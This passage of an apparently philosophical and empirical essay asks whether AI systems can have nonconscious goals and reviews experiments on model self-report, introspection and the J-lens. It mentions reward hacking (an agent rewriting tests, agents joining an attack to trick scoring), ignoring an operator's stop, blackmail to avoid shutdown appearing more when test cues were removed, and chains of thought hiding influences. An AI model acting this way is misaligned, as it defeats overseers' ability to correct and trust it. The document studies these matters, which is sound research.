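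The evidence from priming with related words is also stronger. Harris and colleagues, who are sceptical about goal priming, say that researchers have directly replicated the faster recognition of "nurse" after "doctor" many times. Those experiments usually compare each person with herself over many trials, which makes small effects easier to detect. When researchers reanalysed one such dataset and scaled the effect against differences between people, it was only 0.06. Well-known goal-priming studies reported effects of 0.5 to 1, although a word presumably affects motivation much less directly than it affects recognition of a related word.

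Some of the evidence that the features of automaticity can occur separately depends on the disputed methods. The experiments in which unseen goal words used up executive control, and those in which hidden brand names affected people's choice of drink, need independent replication before they can be relied on much. Without them, there would be less reason to think that pursuing a goal can take up executive control even when people are unaware of pursuing it.

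## Philosophical analysis: what each feature would mean for an AI system

If people can pursue goals without being conscious of them, perhaps an AI system can have goals without being conscious of anything. The argument has three steps:

1. People sometimes pursue goals nonconsciously.
2. So pursuing a goal does not require consciousness.
3. So an AI system without consciousness could have goals.

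This argument depends on only one of the four features of automaticity, unawareness, and the person must be unaware of the goal itself, not just of what prompted it. The priming experiments provide little evidence that people are unaware of the goal itself.

The other three features add nothing to the argument. Suppose a woman is trying to impress a colleague without being aware of it. The effort takes most of her attention, and she would stop as soon as she had a reason to. The argument's first step is true of her, although her pursuit is neither efficient nor uncontrollable. A smoker may have a craving that he did not choose and can't get rid of, but he is painfully aware of it, so his case doesn't support the argument.

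The first step has support besides priming. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, points out that people want many things they are not currently thinking about, such as a holiday in the Seychelles. So a person can have a goal while she is not conscious of it, though the example doesn't show that the goal guides what she does in the meantime.

The third step assumes that the AI system is not conscious, which is also disputable. In *AI & Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that consciousness in near-term AI may be impossible but is not obviously impossible. He mentions a 2017 article in which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and two collaborators argued that a few straightforward changes could make self-driving cars conscious.

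### Could the person have been aware?

The main objection is that the people in priming experiments were conscious and could often have become aware of their goals. Perhaps an unnoticed goal counts as a goal only because the person could have noticed it. Searle (1990) defended a general version of this claim in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*. According to his Connection Principle, an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious.

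His reason is that thoughts represent things under particular aspects. A tenant may want to meet the owner of the corner café without wanting to meet his landlord, even though they are the same person. He would walk to the café in either case, so his walk doesn't show which desire he has. Searle held that we can make sense of such differences in an unconscious state only by treating the state as one that could become conscious. An AI system that could never be conscious would then have no real goals, however purposeful its behaviour.

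In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a similar dispute about which beings have lives that can go well or badly. One view requires the being to be conscious, while the other requires only that it be capable of consciousness. Nonconscious goals in people would show that having a goal doesn't require being conscious. They would leave open whether it requires the capacity for consciousness, because people have that capacity. The third step therefore needs a reason to think that the capacity doesn't matter.

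The best reason to doubt that a goal must be accessible to consciousness is that the capacity to become aware of a goal seems to play no part in how it produces behaviour. Suppose two people have goals that produce the same behaviour in the same way, but a brain injury prevents one of them from ever becoming aware of hers. It would be strange to say that only the other has a goal. Searle can agree that the injured woman has one, because her brain is in a state that healthy people could become conscious of. An early critic replied that, by this reasoning, the rules we unconsciously follow when we pronounce words would also count as accessible in principle, although Searle wanted to exclude them. We can imagine beings who are conscious of those rules, and compared with them, we are like the injured woman.

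The objection is stronger as a claim about how goals form. On Bargh's theory, automatic goals begin as conscious choices, and Custers and Aarts hold that a positive feeling turns an idea into a goal. If either is right, the human cases may show only that an existing goal can operate without consciousness, not that a system that had never been conscious could acquire one.

The argument also has a gap because "conscious" has two meanings. A state can be conscious because there is something it is like to have it, or because the person can reason with it and report it. Participants who can't report a goal lack access to it, but the third step is about systems that lack experience. Participants may still experience a goal they can't report, just as a driver who remembers nothing of her trip may still have experienced every red light. So even flawless priming experiments would not show that a goal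 can exist without experience.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) concludes that a system could in principle have intentional agency without experiencing anything, unless someone shows that agency requires consciousness. Whether agency requires consciousness depends on what having a goal involves.

### Behaviour, representation and reward

According to interpretationists, a system has a goal if attributing goals and beliefs to it is a good way to explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident combined a language model with a written record of memories and a character description. One resident's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This resident invited all the others, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. It would be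 hard to explain what these conversations had in common without attributing that goal to the resident.

This standard might also seem to give a thermostat the goal of keeping a room warm. The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoids this by attributing beliefs and desires to a system only when doing so explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

Representational accounts require an internal state that stands for the desired outcome and helps to cause the behaviour. The Smallville agent easily meets this requirement, because its goal is a sentence that the language model reads when it makes plans. It is harder to tell whether a language model on its own meets it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a model that learned Othello from lists of moves. Researchers trained a second program to work out the contents of all 64 squares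 from the model's internal activity, and the second program was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This is good evidence that the model represented the board, but it does not show that the model had the goal of winning.

David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that to understand an AI system in terms of attitudes such as beliefs and goals, researchers need to know both what it represents and its attitude to that content. A coding system that represents a program passing its tests might have that as a goal, believe that the program already passes, or merely suppose that it does.

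A third approach is based on how the system learned. Patrick Butlin's *Machine learning, functions and goals* argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning (from reward) are agents, while those trained by supervised learning (from examples of correct outputs) are not. Both learn to produce different outputs for different inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output brings about. So only systems trained this way learn to use an output's effects on later inputs.

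Language models don't clearly belong to either group. They first learn to predict text, and developers then often train them further on ratings of their answers. If each answer gets a separate rating, a model has little opportunity to learn how one output could prepare for the next. Training on long tasks with a reward at the end would provide that opportunity.

The three accounts can disagree even about simple systems, as the table shows.

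| System | Interpretation of behaviour | Internal representation | Learning from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, its wiring explains it well enough | Doubtful, though its setting corresponds to a temperature | No |
| Program that learned chess by predicting experts' moves | Yes, if it plays as though to win | Unknown until someone finds a state that represents winning and guides its moves | No |
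| Program that learned chess by winning and losing | Yes | Unknown, for the same reason | Yes |
| Smallville agent planning a party | Yes | Yes, a sentence in its memory | Not for the party, which was in its description |

Some philosophers doubt that goals like the last one belong to the system. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI has genuine agency, partly because it operates within pre-programmed objectives. Goldstein and Levinstein also see a complication in the fact that a user's prompt sets an agent's goals. But where a goal came from doesn't settle whether the system has it. An employee can adopt her manager's goal, and if priming works, participants in priming studies acquire goals from a word puzzle.

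Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest a better test of ownership. A marionette has no desires because the explanation of each movement includes the puppeteer's thoughts about it. A user who asks an agent to organise a party and leaves the details to it has not thought about most of what it will do, so the agent is unlike a marionette. It would be much more like one if she dictated every invitation.

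Instability is a more serious problem, as Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge. Slightly rewording a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to identify a single goal behind that behaviour. They suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own goals, or that all the behaviour may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. The second suggestion is as hard to test as the claim that hidden goals drive all habits, unless its defender says in advance what behaviour would count against it. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires.

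Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile. He rates systems on goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. This helps us compare systems, just as a feature profile helps us compare mental processes. But to rate goal-directedness, we still need to decide what counts as a goal.

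### Desire and feeling

None of the three accounts includes feeling, which some philosophers consider essential to desire. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so an AI system incapable of experience would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act out of duty without taking pleasure in it, and that most theories of desire do not require consciousness. But a majority of theories does not settle the matter. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which surveys recent defences of AI beliefs and desires, also considers two people who favour different theories of desire but agree that both theories make consciousness necessary for desire.

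Mogensen explains part of the disagreement by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person desires whatever she is motivated to bring about. In the attitudinal sense, she must also find the prospect appealing. President George H. W. Bush used the second sense when he said of a budget compromise, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to." Behavioural desires plausibly need not be conscious, but this is less obvious for attitudinal desires, and showing it for one kind does not establish it for the other.

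A goal is a representation of a desired state, so the argument depends on the sense of "desired". In the behavioural sense, the conclusion is the fairly modest one that a system without consciousness could have states that direct its behaviour towards an outcome. In the attitudinal sense, the argument also requires unconscious feelings. Mogensen thinks these may exist, citing experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman in which hidden pictures of happy or angry faces affected how much thirsty people drank but not how they said they felt. Critics suggest that the participants may have had conscious feelings too slight or brief to notice.

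Even if feelings can be unconscious, a language model might not have any. Many theories hold that emotions involve registering changes in one's own body, and language models typically have no body. Mogensen allows that such theories may describe only how emotions arise in living things. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin starts from a more general idea, that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. An AI system might represent things this way without a body, but it is unclear whether this would amount to an unconscious feeling.

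If goals depend on positive feelings, as Custers and Aarts hold, nonconscious goals in people are poor evidence about systems that have no feelings. Someone who argues that AI systems have goals could reply that reward in training serves the same function as positive feelings, but they would need to show this separately.

### Unawareness

A person can be unaware of her goal because she is the kind of being that could have been aware of it. We wouldn't normally call a calculator unaware of the sum it is working out. Calling an AI system unaware of its goal could mean either that it has no experience of the goal or that it has no access to it.

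If being unaware of a goal means having no experience of it, this feature is not useful for describing a system that is not conscious. Such a system would be unaware of everything, so the feature would not distinguish one goal from another. If the system is conscious, the feature could apply as it does to people, but there is no agreed way to test for it.

Unawareness can apply to an AI system if its meaning is changed to a lack of access. A system would be unaware of a goal if the goal affected its behaviour but was not available to the processes that produce its reasoning or its answers about itself. This requires a system that can give such answers, so it would apply to a chatbot but not to an ordinary chess program. Showing that a system is unaware of a goal also requires evidence of the goal other than the system's self-report, since a missing report might otherwise mean that there was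 no goal.

The Smallville agent shows why the two kinds of unawareness need separate names. Its goal might be called nonconscious because the agent may have no experiences, even though the goal is written in memory that the agent can consult when it plans. A participant with a successfully primed goal does have experiences, but that goal might also be called nonconscious because the participant apparently can't report it.

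### Unintentionality

Moors defines an unintentional process in terms of goals, not consciousness, so the feature can apply to any AI system that can have goals about its own activities. A system with no such goals does everything unintentionally, so calling one of its processes unintentional doesn't distinguish it from the others.

Engineers also call behaviour "unintended" when the developer or user did not want it, which creates the main risk of confusion. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program so that it passes its tests, and the agent changes the tests instead. Neither the user nor the developer intended this. But if the agent planned to change the tests, and the plan caused the change, the agent acted intentionally. If a habit from training produced the change without such a plan, the act was unintentional for the agent too, even if it served a goal of passing the tests.

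Conversely, a developer may deliberately train a chatbot to be polite even though the chatbot has no goal of being polite. Its politeness is then intentional only on the developer's part.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their outputs literal meaning. Even if that is true, a model might still have a goal of passing a test. Showing that it has no intentions at all would require a broader argument.

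### Efficiency

The concept of efficiency assumes that tasks share a limited capacity. A language model given eight digits to remember doesn't have to hold them in mind as a person would, because they stay in its input. A developer can also run the second task in a separate copy of the model, which takes no capacity from the first.

The way a model produces text shows where a shared limit might exist. In the standard design, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, the model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

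Every new token passes through the same number of layers, however easy or hard it is to predict. Suppose a model has 80 layers. If it answers immediately, it uses 80 layers of processing to produce the first token of its answer. If it first writes a chain of thought 500 tokens long, it uses 501 × 80 = 40,080. Within one pass, then, the model can't use more layers on a harder problem, though it can get more processing by writing more. (One of the steps in each layer is called "self-attention", but this only means that the numbers for a token take in information from earlier tokens. The name is no evidence that the model has a limited supply of attention like a person's.)

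Efficiency also applies to written reasoning, but its meaning changes. If a system may write only 1,000 tokens and uses 600 on one task, it has 400 left for another. Pursuing a goal would be efficient if it went equally well with a much smaller share of the tokens. Within a single pass, efficiency has no clear application until researchers find a limit that the tasks share. For instance, two tasks may compete for the same internal numbers, so that adding one would impair the other.

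An AI system that answers in a single pass, without written reasoning, may still be serving a goal that it can report and could abandon. Calling a single pass automatic and a chain of thought deliberate would therefore bring back the all-or-none view of automaticity.

### Uncontrollability

Uncontrollability applies to AI systems in almost the same way if a system can have a goal about whether to pursue another of its goals, such as a goal to stop pursuing it. *Once More, Without Feeling* (Mogensen, 2025) mentions plausible views on which autonomy requires consciousness. Someone who holds such a view might deny that a nonconscious system controls anything in the full sense, but we could still ask whether one of its goals can stop it from pursuing another.

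An operator's instruction to stop differs from the system's own goal of stopping. If an operator types "stop" and a coding agent keeps working, the agent may not have taken in the instruction. Or it may have taken it in but never adopted the goal of stopping, in which case it has only disobeyed, like the participants who went on making words after the signal over the intercom. Or it may have adopted the goal and failed to carry it out, which is closer to a person who can't suppress a thought. The operator has failed to control the agent in all three cases, but only the last is evidence that the agent itself can't control the pursuit.

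An operator who can switch off the computer has control over the agent, but this doesn't show that the agent could stop by itself. Similarly, parents can carry a child away from a video game that she can't stop playing.

It may be hard to tell which goals are the system's own. Goldstein and Levinstein note that prediction training, fine-tuning, the developer's standing instructions and the user's requests all shape an agent's behaviour, with no clear order of priority. If an instruction to stop conflicts with a trained tendency to finish tasks, either or neither could count as the system's goal.

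Researchers would therefore need evidence, other than the stopping itself, that an agent has a goal to stop. For example, an agent might cancel its remaining appointments and delete its task list, yet keep returning to the work. An interpretationist would take the cancellations as evidence that it was trying to stop. A representationalist would also want to find an internal state that represents stopping and causes the cancellations.

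## Experiments on language models: self-report, effort and control

Researchers need evidence that a language model has a goal before they can test whether it can report that goal, pursue it with little effort or drop it. Success at a task is a poor measure of whether a model has a goal, because the model may be fully directed at a goal it lacks the skill to reach, just as a bad archer may care a great deal about hitting the target.

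### Separating pursuit from skill

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its ability a model uses for a goal stated in the prompt:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

A model scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, however poor they are, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

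In one task, the model had to build the highest tower it could from two simulated blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10% of the height. Everitt and colleagues also tested how well each model estimated a block's height when that was its only job. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well in the main task. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model reaches 16.2 cm, for example, but would reach 16.8 cm with full use of its measuring skill, its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

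They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Two of those readings differed by 0.12 cm, although either could easily have been wrong by 1 cm. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models' ranking was roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable.

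If a builder measured carefully when that was her only job but carelessly when it was one of several, we would say she wasn't trying her hardest. She might instead be weighing her goal of building the tower against a wish to finish early. Everitt and colleagues recognise that models may have similar competing goals, since developers may have trained them to keep their answers short. They also recorded how long models kept measuring when they were free to stop. But models sometimes get stuck repeating an output, so their persistence, like that of people, could reflect either a goal or a habit.

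*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) added tests of flexibility. The agent coped with changes to its surroundings that didn't affect the task's difficulty, but irrelevant cues that resembled a goal affected what it did. In a person, this might look like goal priming, although the person might instead have mistaken the cue for the target. The study also tested whether the agent's internal activity contained information about the goal, before and after it reasoned. According to representational accounts, having a goal requires such information, but finding it doesn't show that it guides behaviour. None of these tests measures any of the four features of automaticity.

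### Describing what training put there

To test self-report, researchers can give a model a disposition and then ask about it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of either risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour. The models then described their own attitude to risk with significant accuracy, although nothing in the conversation revealed it.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for more detailed self-reports. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices that 100 characters had supposedly made. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five respects, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five random weights, from −100 to +100, and preferred the option with the higher weighted total. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

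The researchers used new choices to infer the weights each model was using. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. They then trained the models to report some characters' weights accurately and tested their reports on others. Finally, they asked about new characters whose preferences the models had to guess, to see whether this training also improved reports about weights that nobody had trained into the models.

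| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

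A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights the model used. At 0.75, they account for about 56%. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation observed in people is about 0.80.

Psychologists would take such results from a person as evidence that she was partly aware of what drove her choices. In one respect the models faced a harder test, because a person can remember her choices and infer her preferences from them. But the models were choosing for Macbeth, and they could describe his preferences without sharing them. Training on the choices may also have taught the models to state the matching weights without inspecting how they decide. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, and they make the same point about Betley's results.

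In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tried to show that language models have privileged access to their own states. They trained models to predict their own behaviour, and each model predicted itself better than other models trained on the same data could predict it. However, a model might do this by silently working out its response and then describing it, just as a woman can predict that she would accept a dinner invitation by imagining receiving it, without knowing why she would accept.

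### Three reasons for silence

In these experiments, researchers asked the models directly, whereas studies of the chain of thought usually examine what a model mentions without being asked. Yanda Chen and colleagues argued in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that a chain of thought does not always reflect what guided the answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledged misleading hints that had been added to questions. In 10,506 cases, a hint influenced the answer. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, in both in about 32%, and in neither in 11.8%. Someone who read only the answers would therefore miss the hint's influence in about two thirds of the cases.

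A model may fail to report a goal or an influence for three different reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

| Reason | A comparable person | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| It could report but does not | A student who leaves a friend's tip out of her essay because nobody asked about help | It reports the influence when someone asks directly |
| Training has taught it not to report | A salesman who has learned never to mention his commission | It reported the influence before that training, or its internal activity still represents what its answers leave out |
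| It has no access | A bystander who sincerely denies that the crowd affected him | It cannot report the influence even when asked and rewarded for accuracy |

When a model acknowledges a hint in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer, lack of access cannot explain the omission. The model may have kept the answer short, or training may have taught it to leave such things out. The rate of omission depended on the kind of hint, and for some models it exceeded 90% when the hint appealed to consistency or involved something unethical. If brevity were the whole explanation, the kind of hint should matter less. The variation therefore slightly favours the training explanation, though some hints may also have seemed more worth mentioning.

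The 11.8% are better candidates for lack of access, but psychologists would question a person before concluding that she was unaware of something her written explanation left out. A person can also notice a hint without realizing that it swayed her, like Darley and Latané's bystanders, so mentioning a hint doesn't always mean acknowledging its influence.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) came closer to questioning the models. It collected answers in which a model had taken a blatantly illogical step without saying so, then showed that model its reasoning in a new conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged an illogical step in all 13 cases that people had confirmed, while Qwen 72B did so in 3 of 10. The researchers concluded that the strongest models know they are making these errors. But Claude also flagged 40 questions in which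 people had confirmed no such error, out of 69 in all, so it was quick to call a step illogical. Spotting a mistake afterwards is also weak evidence that the model noticed it at the time.

Sometimes a model does openly state a goal that its developer never intended. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In the agents' chains of thought, they found the agents' reasons for joining the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The most common reason was to learn how the agents' test was scored so that they could trick the scoring.

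### What a model can put into words

To find out whether a model has access to a piece of information, researchers can look inside the model for that information in a form it could report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), a paper from a team at Anthropic, proposes a way to do this. The idea comes from a theory of human consciousness in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

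Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in a token's list of numbers at a given layer would affect what the model writes, at that point or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

word scores = U × J × h.

Here h is the list of numbers at one layer, and J is the average effect of a small change in h on the numbers in the last layer. U is the model's own table for turning last-layer numbers into a score for each word. A high score for "spider" means the model is in a state that usually makes it more likely to write "spider", even if it isn't about to. The researchers call this tool the J-lens. At any one point, at most a few dozen words score well above chance. The J-space is the part of the model's activity that such a small set of words can reproduce.

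Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a typical concept, the J-space held only 6–7% of the variation in the model's representation, yet it largely determined what the model reported. In one test, the model thought of something from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. When the researchers replaced the J-space part of the model's representation of its choice with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced everything outside the J-space instead, this happened in only 5% of trials.

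Other processing did not depend on the J-space. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages.

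In another experiment, the model had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires counting characters. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and attempts to change numbers there did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. After the researchers removed the strongest J-space content at each point, Sonnet could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage.

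The model's line breaking resembles skilled typing, in which people use knowledge of the keyboard that they cannot easily report. If a person behaved like the model here, psychologists would say the count guided her without her being aware of it at the time, though she had access to it, since she could give the count when asked. People are similarly unaware of the feel of their shoes until someone mentions it.

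Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a working definition of automaticity in language models, though it matches human automaticity only in part. The definition is reasonable as a label for processing that a model cannot currently report, but it covers only access, not efficiency or control.

The J-lens can also provide evidence about hidden goals. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model disposed to write malicious code, and the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in its J-space even on ordinary prompts. This is some evidence that a model can leave out of its answers something it holds in a reportable form. But a word in the J-space does not amount to a goal. In a test where Sonnet could blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown, "leverage" and the start of "blackmail" appeared as it read the emails, yet it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs.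 When the researchers removed the words that marked the situation as a test, Sonnet attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Sonnet may have represented blackmail only as something to avoid, just as a person can think of blackmail without wanting to commit it.

The lens has a vocabulary of single tokens, so it can miss a concept that needs several, and some of its readings make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space. A goal's absence from the lens therefore doesn't show that the model lacks access to it. Experts have criticised the work, including Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions. The work still needs independent replication on models from other developers.

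### Noticing and steering internal activity

Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, tested whether models notice changes to their own internal activity. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he added the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, while a model was answering, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed the change and named the concept, and some other models did so less often. Lindsey considers it important that Opus reported the injection immediately, before its own text could have revealed the concept. He thinks that details in its reports, such as calling the thought "overly intense", may be embellishment.

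The test needs trials with no injection, because a subject who says yes every time would otherwise get a perfect score. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt tells the model that half the trials are controls. In a person, correct answers with few false alarms would count as evidence of awareness, at least of the injected thought itself. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that such reports rely on a particular route inside the model. When they disabled the 1% of components carrying information between tokens that best relayed J-space content, the rate of reporting an injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling random components did not reduce it.

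*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, 2025) borrowed neurofeedback, a technique in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. The model was given sentences with labels that reflected how strongly each one activated a certain internal pattern. It learned to predict the labels and to raise or lower the activation, but only for a small part of its possible patterns. According to *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, success depends partly on the number of examples and on whether the pattern has a clear meaning. The survey also reports that DeepSeek-R1 cannot detect the length of its own reasoning.

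Human neurofeedback counts as control in Moors's sense even if the person changes the signal indirectly, for example by thinking of a spider to raise her heart rate. A model may likewise shift its activations indirectly, by representing content like that of the labelled sentences. Changing a signal, whether directly or indirectly, is a much weaker form of control than dropping a goal.

Gurnee and colleagues tested models' control over what they hold in mind. Sonnet copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits, and "orange" ranked highest in the J-lens readings. When the researchers told models to ignore a concept as irrelevant to the task, the concept appeared much less often than when they told them to concentrate on it. But when they told models not to think about the concept, it appeared about as often as when the prompt merely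 mentioned it.

The model's failure to suppress a forbidden concept resembles people's failure to suppress unwanted thoughts, but it may have a simpler cause. Merely mentioning the concept activated it on most trials, and forbidding it did not undo this. In a person, activation by a mention without any instruction would count as unintentional, though it would be the activation of a concept and not of a goal. The activation would count as uncontrollable only if the person had tried and failed to suppress it. It is uncertain whether the model adopted a goal of suppression, but one sign that it did is that "damn" appeared in the J-space when the forbidden concept intruded.

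Another experiment adapted a test of human awareness in which people must avoid giving an answer that a cue has brought to mind. Sonnet read a sentence about croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the country it described or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected how well the model named France, but the model then failed to avoid France about five times as often. When a person can produce a word but not avoid it, psychologists take this as a sign that she was unaware of it. The result fits the idea that the J-space supplies something like the awareness that people use for control. The experiment used 63 sentences, and removing a different country also raised the failure rate slightly.

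Persistence alone doesn't show that a model's pursuit of a goal is uncontrollable. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), reasoning models received questions that lacked information needed for an answer. Most models' reasoning raised the possibility early on that information might be missing, but instead of stopping, they usually kept returning to the question. A student who does the same in an exam may be unable to stop, or may be hoping for marks for trying. Without evidence that the models had a goal of stopping, the result shows only persistence, as with Bargh's participants who carried on after the signal.

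*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that four models, including versions of Claude and Qwen, responded to whether a source described its methods in a scientific style but hardly to whether its statistics were possible. With or without written reasoning, scores for impossible statistics stayed within 0.03 of scores for valid ones on the study's scale. Reasoning did not correct this bias, but that isn't evidence that the models were unable to control it. People who read a persuasive article without checking its figures may do better once someone tells them to check.

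### Effort with and without written reasoning

The bias in judging sources is also relevant to efficiency, because it appeared in full when the models wrote no reasoning. Written reasoning doesn't always improve performance. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same series on questions about what other people believe or feel. Reasoning models did better on one set of questions, ToMBench, but non-reasoning models did better in every comparison on a second set, ToMATO, and in most comparisons on a third, HiToM.

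This shows that some judgements about other minds don't need written reasoning. They may still require a lot of processing, since a single pass through a large model takes a great deal of computation. The paired models may also differ in other ways, and the comparison lacks the second task needed to test efficiency.

Gurnee and colleagues ran something closer to such a test. They had Sonnet do two other tasks silently while it copied a sentence. When both tasks were to hold a concept in mind, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, the two concepts often appeared in the J-lens at the same token, about as often as expected if they did not affect each other (46% against 53%). When one task was to hold a concept in mind and the other was to work out 3² − 2, the two rarely appeared together (9% against an expected 29%). The answer to the calculation appeared somewhere in the response on 95% of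 trials when the calculation was the only silent task, and on 72% when the model also held a concept in mind.

A drop of 23 percentage points under a second task would count as evidence that a person's mental arithmetic was not fully efficient. For the model, it suggests that tasks compete for limited internal processing capacity. However, the researchers measured whether the answer appeared in the J-lens, not whether the model could give it. A psychologist would normally ask the person for the answer.

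Writing out steps seems to ease this limit. When the researchers removed the strongest J-space content, Sonnet's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replace results the model would otherwise have to hold internally, much as paper helps a person with long division.

None of these studies tested whether pursuing a goal is efficient. Everitt and colleagues' models measured less carefully when measuring was part of a larger task, but they did the parts one after another, so competition for capacity may not be the cause. A better experiment would repeat the tower task while the model silently did arithmetic at each step. If the model became less goal-directed but could still measure accurately while doing the arithmetic, the extra load would have impaired its pursuit of the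 goal and not just its ability to measure.

| Feature | Test | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness of a disposition | Asking for decision weights learned from examples | Reports correlated at about 0.5 with the weights used, and at about 0.75 after training | Training may have taught the report along with the preference |
| Unawareness of an influence | Checking whether models mention a misleading hint | 55.4% mentioned it only in their reasoning, and 11.8% nowhere | Not volunteering something differs from having no access to it |
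| Unawareness as lack of access | Exchanging concepts in the J-space | Reports changed, but line breaks and the language of the text did not | The lens misses some concepts, and others enter the J-space on request |
| Unintentionality | Mentioning a concept without any instruction | The concept became active on most trials | Activating a concept is not adopting a goal |
| Efficiency | Silent arithmetic while holding a concept | The answer appeared on 72% of trials instead of 95% | The test measured the J-lens reading, not the model's answer |
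| Uncontrollability | Telling models not to think about a concept | The concept appeared about as often as after a mere mention | The model may never have adopted a goal of suppressing it |
| Uncontrollability | Feedback on internal activity | Models learned to steer some patterns, which counts against it for those | Steering a pattern does not show that a model can drop a goal |
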